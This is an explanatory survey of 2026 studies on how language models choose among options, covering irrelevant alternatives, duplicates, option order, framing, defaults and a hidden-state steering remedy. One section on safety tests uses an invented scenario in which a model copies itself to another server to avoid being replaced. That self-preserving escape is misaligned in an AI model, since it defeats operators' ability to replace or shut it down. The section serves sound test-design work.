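A language model chooses by writing text. Suppose a prompt lists the direct train as option A and the Hanover train as option B, and asks for a letter. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the same softmax function that game-playing programs apply to their actions. Here the scores depend on the prompt *x*:

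P(i | x) = exp(uᵢ(x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ(x) / τ)

where uᵢ(x) is the score of token *i* and τ is a setting called the *temperature*. At a high temperature the choice is close to random, and near zero the model almost always writes the token with the highest score. If A scores 2.0, B scores 1.3 and τ is 1, the odds of A over B are exp(0.7), or about two to one.

This looks like Luce's rule, in which every option has a fixed strength and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that it is also equivalent to the conditional logit, a standard economic model in which the chooser adds random noise to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest sum. Both models satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

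This is not guaranteed for a language model, because it computes the scores from the whole prompt, which includes the menu. Adding a coach as option C changes *x*, so the scores of both trains can change too. Action masks avoid this problem because they remove actions after the network has computed its scores.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the problem with a survey question about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" 84 percent and "not very important" 7 percent, odds of 12 to 1. When the researcher deletes "not at all important", which the model hardly ever chose, the figures might become 75 and 15 percent, or 5 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but the models repeatedly behaved this way.

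### Twelve models choose investments

Buchanan and Foster, two economists, tested twelve models in June 2026. Each prompt described two or three portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and read their scores directly. For the other five, the researchers mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They ran six tests:

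- *Completeness*: does the model answer with a letter that is on the menu?
- *Reflexivity*: does it split its choices evenly between two identical portfolios?
- *Monotonicity*: does it favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk?
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, does it prefer X to Z?
- *Continuity*: if one portfolio improves gradually until it overtakes another, is there a point at which the model is indifferent?
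- *IIA*: do the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the menu also includes a third that is worse than both?

The researchers also corrected for position by swapping the order of the portfolios in every test except reflexivity, which was meant to measure the effect of position. All twelve models scored a perfect 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table shows their other scores.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
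|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
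| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

A reflexivity score of 1 means that the model splits its choices evenly between identical portfolios, and 0 means that it always picks the same letter. Eleven of the twelve models did worse on this test than on IIA. Failing it does not in itself hurt the investor, who gets the same portfolio either way.

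The IIA score for one comparison is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. It is 1 if the odds don't change and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. A low score partly reflects how decisive a model is in general. If all its scores are twice as far apart, the same relative disturbance produces a D twice as large. Gemma 4, which did worst, had the most widely spread scores, and the smaller Llama, which did best, had the least spread. Gemini did well despite widely spread scores, so this is only part of the explanation.

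The models' rankings were much more stable than the strength of their preferences. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the open-weight models' scores for the two letters differed by 6.1 on average, or odds of about 450 to one. An extra option that cut these odds to a third would leave them at 150 to one, and the model would still choose the same portfolio almost every time. The same cut would reverse the more frequent choice if the odds started at 1.2 to one.

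Swapping the positions of two portfolios had a similar pattern of effects. In 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, the open-weight models never chose the same position before and after the swap. They did so in 14 percent of comparisons where one portfolio offered a higher return for more risk, and in 42 percent where the two were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences. The user may have a clear preference even when the model is nearly indifferent. For example, a booking agent may be almost indifferent between two trains only because the traveller forgot to say that she needs a refundable ticket.

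Buchanan and Foster also trained the smaller Llama model to adopt particular attitudes to risk. When they trained it only to match the intended differences in utility, its IIA score fell from 0.920 to 0.587 for one target attitude and 0.355 for another. They then added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency, including any change in the odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a worse third one was added, and the scores rose to 0.800 and 0.948. Developers can train a model to ignore irrelevant options, at least in a domain this narrow, but they may have to train for it explicitly.

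### Adding options to a decision model

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used tasks that, unlike portfolio choices, have correct answers. It tested one version of Jev, a commercial model made by TypeSafe. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing an answer. The researchers, who work at the company AltSlate Labs, registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev, which cost $6.79.

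In most of the calls, Jev read a short message and had to identify what the customer or user wanted. For each message, the researchers called the correct label A and the most plausible wrong label B. They focused on 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which Jev had given each label a probability of at least 5 percent. They offered A and B alone, then added a third option and measured how much the logarithm of P(A)/P(B) changed.

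This measure is in *nats*. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by 2.72, a shift of 0.2 nats by 1.22, and a shift of 0.52 nats by 1.68. Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same request twice, so the researchers subtracted this noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

| Added option | Typical shift, two main datasets (nats) | Average shift towards A (nats) | Top answer changed, banking messages |
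|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20 and 0.23 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 and 0.21 | 0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to A | 0.31 and 0.26 | 0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to B | 0.32 and 0.24 | 0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 and 0.43 | 0.36 | 14.7% |

The last column covers all 1,000 banking messages, including those where Jev showed little or no uncertainty. Repeating the same request changed the top answer only 1 percent of the time.

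The result in the first row is the hardest to justify. A news topic is irrelevant to what a bank customer wants, and Jev gave it at most 0.1 percent of the probability, yet including it changed the odds between the other two labels. The result in the fourth row has a more natural explanation, since a label similar to the wrong answer takes probability away from that answer, which helps the correct one.

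The shifts grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 nats for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1 nat can lower a probability of 70 percent to 46 percent or raise it to 86 percent. On the longest lists, unrelated padding also tended to shift probability toward the wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent. Options interfered with each other only when they were listed under the same question. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same request had almost no effect on Jev's answer to the original one.

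A threshold such as "act only if the probability is above 70 percent" may therefore need adjusting whenever someone adds an option. Rajput and colleagues tested one model on short texts with brief labels, so their figures may not apply to a general-purpose agent.

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) ran a similar test at Intel on Laya, an open model of the same kind. They added options to each list one at a time. Each time the list doubled in length, the log-odds of the correct answer over a fixed wrong one rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats, so IIA failed again, but here the extra options helped.

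Accuracy still fell, because every extra option is another possible mistake. In most of their tests, it followed the rule

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − c × log(K − 1)

where p is the share of correct answers and K is the number of options. If IIA held and every wrong answer were equally tempting, c would be 1, but the researchers measured values from 0.68 to 0.88. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time with two options, which is odds of 19 to 1. With twelve options, it would be right 63 percent of the time if c were 1, and 76 percent if c were 0.75. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a value below 1 doesn't by itself prove that IIA fails. The rule also broke down on a mixed list of 35 labels, where one version of Laya got 54 percent right instead of the predicted 64.

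Khan and colleagues then asked Laya to compare the correct answer with each wrong one separately, and counted a question as correct if Laya preferred the correct answer in every pair. This count predicted Laya's accuracy on the longest lists to within 4.7 percentage points, but the probabilities calculated from the pairs were wrong by 9 to 23 points on average. As with the investments, the ranking of the options carried over between menus much better than the strength of the preferences did.

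In 22 to 38 percent of its mistakes on the longest lists, Laya had preferred the correct answer to every wrong answer when comparing them in pairs. In these cases it chose an option from the long list that it had rejected in a direct comparison, which violates Sen's condition alpha. These results come from messages that a language model wrote and labelled.

### Copying an option

Suppose a planner chooses the direct train with probability 0.6 and the Hanover train with probability 0.4. A second ticket seller then lists the same Hanover train. The economist Gerard Debreu used a similar example against Luce's rule in 1960.

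Under Luce's rule, the copy has the same strength as the original. The strengths are now 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.4, so the direct train's probability falls to 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. In *elimination by aspects*, a theory that Amos Tversky published in 1972, the chooser picks a feature, discards the options that lack it, and repeats until one option remains. No feature distinguishes the Hanover train from its copy, so the two are kept or discarded together and split the original's 0.4 probability.

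| | Direct train | Hanover train | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| After, by elimination by aspects | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Rajput and colleagues made the same comparison by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. On average, Jev gave the correct answer a probability of 0.656 before the paraphrase was added and 0.640 after. Luce's rule predicted about 0.49, so elimination by aspects came much closer. But elimination by aspects also predicted that the wrong answer and its paraphrase would share their probability equally, and the paraphrase got only 0.124 of their combined 0.360. This uneven split may have some justification, since a paraphrase can fit the message better or worse than the original wording. The paraphrase scored higher than the original in a quarter of cases.

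An agent does better to violate IIA here, because a second seller gives the traveller no reason to give up the direct train. If the planner followed Luce's rule, a railway could list the Hanover train ten times and cut the direct train's probability to 0.6 / 4.6, or 13 percent. Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately, came close to following the rule. Unrelated options hardly affected its odds, but the paraphrase took a large share of probability from the correct answer. An ideal planner would ignore unrelated options and recognise duplicates, and a single test of IIA cannot check for both.

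### Changing the order

In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in five sets of questions and counted how often the answer changed. On average, shuffling changed 5.3 percent of answers for Jev, 9.8 percent for a model called Mercury Decide and 13.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Luna gave the same answers when given the same request again, so the order must have caused its changes. On difficult exam questions with ten options, shuffling changed 27.7 percent of Luna's answers.

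Shuffling the options changed more answers when the list was longer. It changed 4.7 percent of the open model Qwen3-8B's answers about banking messages with two options, and 17 percent with twenty. To measure how sure the model was without any influence from the order, the researchers also asked it a yes-or-no question about each option alone. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the leading option had less than 80 percent of the probability by this measure, and 7 percent when it had at least 99.9 percent. Longer lists contain more close rivals, so the model is unsure more often. You can't tell this from its ordinary answers, because the average confidence it reported was at least 93 percent whether or not it was unsure.

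In one experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the three leading options in place and rearranged only the other seventeen, which Qwen3-8B had practically ruled out. This changed 15.3 percent of the model's answers, about as many as rearranging the three leading options did (14 percent). A simple preference for the first position or the letter A cannot explain this result, because the leading options kept their positions and letters.

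The direction of the effect also varies. In four of six tests, Laya was 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer came first than when it came last, although Khan and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the data. But *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that in a shopping test with three products, five of six models, including GPT-5 and o3, were less likely to choose a product when it was listed first.

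### Scoring the options separately

One remedy is to ask about each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, and adding options then changed the ratio between two labels by no more than 0.02 nats. However, Jev could not compare the labels when it judged them one at a time, and choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from a list. With 128 options, the gap was almost 16 points.

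Huang and colleagues combine both methods in a procedure that they call Runoff:

1. The model scores each option alone. The program keeps the highest-scoring options until they hold at least 99 percent of the probability, with a minimum of three.
2. The model compares the remaining options several times, with each one taking every position once. The program averages the results.

The options that survive the first step form a considered set, and the others can no longer influence the model's choice in the second. On the two open models studied most closely, accuracy was 63.3 percent with separate scoring alone and 69 percent with Runoff. Shuffling the options changed none of Runoff's answers. With GPT-6 Luna, Runoff again removed the effect of order, and accuracy rose from 75.4 to 77 percent. A common alternative, which rotates the full list and averages the results, was slightly more accurate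 at 77.2 percent, but shuffling still changed 6.6 percent of its answers.

Runoff's shortlist may leave out the best option. This happened more often on questions that required reasoning, where Runoff trailed the rotation method by a few points. An added option can still affect the choice if it reaches the second step. In a test with an agent that operates a computer, Runoff raised the number of completed tasks from 21 to 27 of 316 with one model and from 9 to 14 with a smaller one. The gains are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that the method can help when an agent makes many choices in a row.

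### Decoys and compromises

The third portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test was worse than both of the others, so it gave no obvious advantage to either. A classic decoy is worse than only one of the other options, like the third camera that made camera B more popular. If it raises the share of that option, which it resembles, the result is called an *attraction effect*. In Rajput and colleagues' study, a label similar to the wrong answer did the opposite, taking probability from that answer. But such a label isn't an inferior version of the wrong answer, and the researchers leave tests with true decoys to future work.

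*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) compared choices with and without a decoy in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the results for conscientiousness, one of the personality traits examined, adding the decoy raised GPT-4o's rate of choosing option A from 15.3 to 38.1 percent but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 33.9 to 13.9 percent. The models chose the decoy in less than 3 percent of cases. A decoy that works on one model may therefore not work on another, even one from the same company.

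Itzhak and colleagues also found decoy effects in models trained to follow instructions, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). A 2025 study by Kevin Bösch found them in agents that operate websites, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which Bösch co-wrote with Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and others.

A *compromise effect* occurs when adding an option makes an existing one more popular by turning it into the middle choice. If the menu has a €70 coach that takes nine hours and a €120 train that takes six, adding a €250 flight may make the train more popular. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes tests for attraction and compromise effects, but with models that imitate particular people. A model that shows the effect in those tests may be accurate, because the person it imitates might show it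 too. In an agent that acts on someone's behalf, the effect is a fault unless the added option provides new information about the existing one.

### Whether reasoning helps

Buchanan and Foster repeated part of their experiment with four small open models, requiring them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The preference for a position grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats. Qwen 3 (8B) switched from slightly favouring the first position to favouring the second more strongly. These models are much weaker than current reasoning models, which learn to reason during training.

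Halimeh and colleagues tested six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a simulated grocery shop. They either preselected a product or showed a message about what other people chose, without adding or removing products. With reasoning set to high, the agents followed the preselection less often but responded more to the social message. The reduced effect of preselection appeared mostly in each company's larger model, and the increased response to the message mostly in the smaller ones. More reasoning therefore doesn't protect an agent from every kind of influence, and how it changes the effects of decoys or option order would need separate tests.

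### Safety tests with short menus

Safety researchers sometimes put a model in a scenario with only two or three courses of action. In an invented example, researchers tell a model that its operator will replace it tonight. The model can accept this or copy itself to another server, and it copies itself in 30 percent of runs. In real use, it could also object in writing, ask for a delay or alert someone else.

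If the model satisfied Luce's axiom, the test would give the odds between copying and accepting on any menu with both options, but not how often it would do either. If it objected in 80 percent of runs on a longer menu, it would copy itself in 6 percent and accept in 14 percent. If the longer menu also shifted the odds between copying and accepting by 1 nat, as the longest lists did for Jev, it could copy itself in anywhere from about 3 to 11 percent of runs.

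If a model makes definite choices, satisfies alpha and accepts replacement on the short menu, it won't copy itself on any longer menu that still allows it to accept. If such a model copies itself on the short menu, it might still prefer to object when a longer menu offers that option. But Laya sometimes chose answers from a long list that it had rejected when they were offered in pairs, so testers can't assume a model satisfies alpha without checking. Even a model that does might choose some other harmful action that the short menu left out.

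How testers write the list of options can also affect the result. Listing three versions of "accept" might lower the rate of copying, depending on how the model treats duplicates. The order of the options may matter more than usual, because a dilemma is meant to be a close call, and Buchanan and Foster found that position influenced close calls most.

A forced choice may also hide useful answers. Llama 3.1 (70B) gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens that weren't on the investment menu. Some of these may have been formatting marks, and discarding such tokens does little harm in a test about portfolios. In a safety test, though, an answer outside the menu could be a refusal or a better plan. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examines whether models can come up with options beyond the two offered in a moral dilemma.

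Short menus are still useful because they isolate one trade-off and show what a model does when it finds no better option, which may also happen in practice. To study wider menus, testers could adopt the method that Khan and colleagues used on Laya. They could start with the two original actions, add one alternative at a time, shuffle the order, and finish with a version in which the model proposes its own actions. If the model stops copying itself once "object in writing" is on the menu, but never proposes objecting when it has to generate its own actions, the designer should add that option to the agent's menu.

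## Experiments that reword the same options

A tester can also keep the options the same and change only how they are described, for example from "90 percent on time" to "10 percent late". If the booking agent then buys a different ticket, the tester has to rule out other explanations before attributing the change to the framing.

An agent may choose differently because the two listings give different information, so the tester should check that each one states or implies every fact in the other. The difference may also be due to chance. An agent that picks the direct train in 60 percent of runs will answer two identical requests differently 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the tester needs many runs of each version. Even if a difference persists over many runs, it may depend on some incidental word and not on the contrast between "on time" and "late". To find out, the tester can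 paraphrase each listing without changing its frame and see how much the choices shift.

### A vote in two wordings

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to vote in a life-or-death scenario. In the first wording, every living human must choose A or B. The prompt reads, "If you choose option A, you will survive", but anyone who chooses B will die if less than half of people choose it. The second wording gives the outcome for each majority. If more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, but "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive."

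Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of responses to the first wording (70 of 1,640) and 68.8 percent of responses to the second (1,128 of 1,640). The three Mistral models went from 0 to 100 percent, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. Refusals and other unusable answers made up 6 percent of responses to the first wording and 10 percent of those to the second, far too few to account for the gap.

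Chance can't explain the result either. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, so one model's 20 answers to the same prompt may be nearly identical. The number of models is therefore stronger evidence than the number of trials. Wang and Zhang used only one wording for each frame, so the result could depend on those particular sentences. They also suggest that framing matters more when models can't communicate, but they did not test models that could.

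The two versions are not quite equivalent, as the table shows.

| Your vote | Share choosing B | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less than half | You survive (stated) | You survive (implied) |
| A | More than half | You survive (stated) | You survive (stated) |
| B | Less than half | You die (stated) | You die (stated) |
| B | More than half | You survive (implied) | You survive (stated) |
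| Either | Exactly half | You survive (stated for A, implied for B) | No information |

Wang and Zhang count an exact tie as survival for everyone in both versions, although the second prompt doesn't cover ties. A tie among billions of voters is too unlikely to matter much. A more important difference is that the first prompt states the guarantee for A voters outright, while a reader of the second has to work it out. The second prompt also doesn't specify who is voting.

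The wording may also be evidence about how other people will vote. If everyone reads the same text, a promise of safety for A voters will probably lead most of them to choose A, and a vote for B will then be fatal and save nobody. Under the second wording, a model might expect enough votes for B that its own could help protect the other B voters. This could give a model that wants to save others a good reason to change its vote. It doesn't matter to a model that cares only about its own survival, because voting A guarantees that under either wording.

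Some models may have missed the implied guarantee. In an exploratory comparison, models given the second wording chose B in 25 percent of responses with visible reasoning and 81 percent of those without. The gap between the two wordings was 25 points with visible reasoning and 76 points without. The two groups of responses may come from different models, so reasoning is not necessarily the cause.

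### Reading more before choosing

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used a more careful design. Like the human disease problem, each of their four scenarios puts 600 units at risk, such as people in an outbreak or hectares in a wildfire. A safe option saves a third of them for certain, and a risky one saves either all or none. The researchers wrote a gain version and a loss version of every scenario, added two paraphrases of each, and randomized the order of the options. They ran each version 30 times per model at each setting.

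Seven information cards covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. Depending on the setting, the model could read no cards before choosing, or up to two, three or four. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
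| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Before most of the runs, the researchers decided that a gap under ten points would matter little in practice. Eight of the 18 gaps with cards were below ten. The plan also required the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie within ten points of zero, and only two gaps met that standard, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two. Six results were inconclusive, and in the other ten the wording clearly mattered. A second analysis, which included the paraphrases and so gave the original scenarios more weight, put six of the 18 within the limit.

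The reason the cards helped is unclear. Most of them gave reasons against the gamble, which favored the safe option under either wording. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording, even without cards. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option 38 percent of the time without cards and 89 percent with two. Because the gain-wording rate was already 100 percent, anything that made the safe option more attractive would have narrowed the gap. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which may have weakened the original frame. The procedure may also have mattered, since the models answered in one step without cards but in two steps with them.

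Wording within a frame also mattered. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points between the original wording and its paraphrases, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one version, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". The gain version mentions only the 200 who are saved, a weakness it shares with the original disease problem. The models may also have recognised that famous problem from their training data.

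The researchers gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students. When students opened no cards or one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent in the loss scenarios, a gap of 19 points based on the unrounded percentages. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four.

This doesn't show that reading the cards made students less sensitive to wording, because students chose how many to open, and those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with. Every student also saw the two gain scenarios (an outbreak and a reserve fund) before the two loss scenarios (a storm and a wildfire), so the gap could reflect the topic or tiredness instead of the wording. Students opened all four cards in 54 percent of the earlier decisions but only 34 percent of the later ones. A better test would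 assign the number of cards at random and show each topic in both wordings.

### Reasoning models, gains and losses

All six models in the card study answered without reasoning first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that those trained to reason were largely insensitive to whether options were worded as gains or losses, while ordinary conversational models were highly sensitive to it. The reasoning group included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every version of a question ten times, with the options in both orders.

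The two studies don't contradict each other. Both tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ge and colleagues placed in the conversational group. But the studies used "framing" to mean different things. Ge and colleagues offered three pairs of gambles, first as money to win and then as money to lose.

| Option A | Option B | Average result of A | Average result of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
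| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so a sensible chooser may well answer differently. Someone who cares only about the average result should take A in the second pair when the money is a gain, and B when it is a loss. The researchers allow for this in their measure:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

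where p is the share of answers that choose A. A model gets a perfect score if it picks A for gains exactly as often as it picks B for losses.

The problem is that other choosers also get a perfect score of 1. People in such experiments often take the sure 3,500 when it is presented as a gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. Framing researchers usually look for this pattern, and it gets the same score as tossing a coin every time. A cautious chooser that always takes the certain amount, whether it is presented as a gain or a loss, scores 0. This scoring may help explain why the 360 people in the study seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models did.

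Other results support the view that reasoning models calculate. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the better average result, while the leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. Calculating averages gives a clear answer in the second pair, but both options in the card study's outbreak save 200 people on average, so the wording could still affect the choice. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give reasoning models options with equal averages and describe the same outcomes in both wordings.

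Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the models' choices changed, and the conversational models' choices changed most. This experiment too changes more than the wording, because a short list gives less information than the odds do. In the first pair, the average payoffs differ by only 0.36, so a list of 20 payoffs will often make the worse option look better.

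### Defaults

Shops and booking sites often preselect an option, which the buyer gets unless she changes it. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared how 14 models and a group of people responded to such defaults. In their game, the player chose one of several baskets of prizes. A table showed how many points each kind of prize was worth but hid how many of each kind a basket contained, and the player had to spend two points to reveal each number. In half of the games, the player could accept a default basket at the start. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what they were worth.

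People chose that basket 51 percent of the time when nothing marked it and 88 percent of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not differ significantly from people. GPT-5 chose the default 99 percent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting. At its medium setting, which cost roughly 100 times as much, it chose the default less often than people did.

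The models that always accepted the default may not have been making a mistake. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that they earned 179.5 points on average. People earned 175 with the default, and the researchers estimated that optimal play would earn about 184. Without the default, GPT-4o mini earned only 143, partly because it spent points revealing far too many numbers.

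Better evidence of indiscriminate acceptance comes from a second kind of game, in which the program suggested a basket at random and revealed its largest number for free. In the 2025 results, people took an early suggestion 37 percent of the time and a default 88 percent of the time. Claude 3 Haiku took 99 percent of the suggestions and 100 percent of the defaults, so it hardly distinguished a useful cue from a random one. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them 12 games played by people, did not remove their sensitivity to these cues.

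The sentence that introduces a default can affect a model's choices as much as the default itself. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven models on two four-player games. In the extraction game, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared pool, which collapses if they take more than 92 in total. In the contribution game, each player gives 0 to 30 tokens, and everyone loses what they gave if the total is below 60.

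The prompt first announced a number as the model's own move, for example 26 tokens, and then added one of four sentences. The researchers measured the default's pull:

pull = P(number, with the default) − P(number, without it)

If a model gives 26 a probability of 5 percent without the default and 60 percent with it, the pull is 0.55. These probabilities come from the models' token scores, so the results contain little sampling noise.

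| Sentence about the number | Pull, extraction game | Pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected; you can change it if you want | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default; select whatever number you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests it; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third sentence, which stresses the model's freedom to choose, weakened the default's pull in both games. The fourth, which the researchers call instructive, strengthened it compared with the first in the extraction game but weakened it in the contribution game. In one extreme case, Llama 3.3 gave a default of 18 tokens a probability of 99 percent after the first sentence and 0 after the third. GPT-5.1 gave a default of 26 tokens a probability of at least 92 percent whichever sentence followed. The pool would collapse if all four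 players took 26 tokens.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the model. The contribution game casts some doubt on this, because GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 showed almost no pull there with any of the sentences. The models answered without reasoning, and the study used only one sentence of each type. Because those sentences differ in several ways, the study can't show which words made the difference.

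### When an agent should follow a default

A default can be a recommendation or a record of what someone wants. A booking agent follows the traveller's wishes when it keeps the "second class, aisle seat" setting she saved in her profile. But if the travel site has preselected a €20 insurance policy, that default mostly reflects the company's interest in selling it.

An agent also has to consider what it costs to check. Suppose a default is the user's best option with probability *q*, and that she loses an amount *L* on average when it isn't. If checking costs *c* and always finds the best option, the agent should accept the default without checking when

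(1 − q) × L < c

Suppose, with invented figures, that the saved seat is right 95 percent of the time and that a wrong seat is as bad for her as losing €5. The expected loss is 25 cents, which is less than the bother of a question. If the insurance is worth buying only one time in ten and otherwise wastes €20, the expected loss is €18 and the agent should check. Accepting the default in the basket game was similarly reasonable, because unnecessary checking could easily use up the few points it might gain.

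The prompts in Montero-Porras and colleagues' study didn't say who had chosen the number or why. A line that presents 26 as the model's own move reads almost like an order. Inviting the model to pick any number it likes makes clear that it isn't one, so the models had a reason to follow the default less. But a fall from 99 percent to 0 is hard to justify, since the first sentence had already allowed Llama to change the number. The permissive sentence weakened bad defaults and also good ones, including 11 tokens, which is close to the best amount for the group.

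A tester could distinguish sensible deference from mere compliance by keeping the wording the same and changing who set the default. A booking agent should be more willing to keep a default the traveller chose than one a seller chose, and should drop either if the traveller has asked for something else.

### Attempts at a remedy

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a remedy inside the model. They first built 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote these in three ways: describing the situation in terms of particular values, stressing the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other, or describing one option more vividly. They also made ordinary paraphrases as a control. The table shows how often the models changed their decisions after each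 kind of rewrite, followed by the figure for paraphrases.

| Type of rewording | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
| Short or long term | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Vivid language changed up to 17 percent of decisions, but an ordinary paraphrase, used as the control, changed at least as many. Changing the values expressed in the wording had a much larger effect, but it sometimes changed the facts too. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out the claim that the post is harmful. An AI judge rated the rewritten versions as faithful to the facts, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of people, but a model that changed its decision in this case may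 have done so because that claim was missing.

The remedy, called VALIGN, leaves the model's weights as they are. It adds an instruction to set aside urgency and vividness and decide by core values, and then changes the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text at some point in its processing. Before this, the researchers ask the model what values guide its decisions and extract a direction *w* from its hidden state. They also find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, in which rewording for time and vividness shifts the hidden state most. For each new decision, the program calculates

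h\* = h + αw

h′ = h\* − Σᵢ (h\* · vᵢ) vᵢ

where h is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the push. The first line moves the state towards the model's stated values, and the second removes the part that lies along the four sensitive directions.

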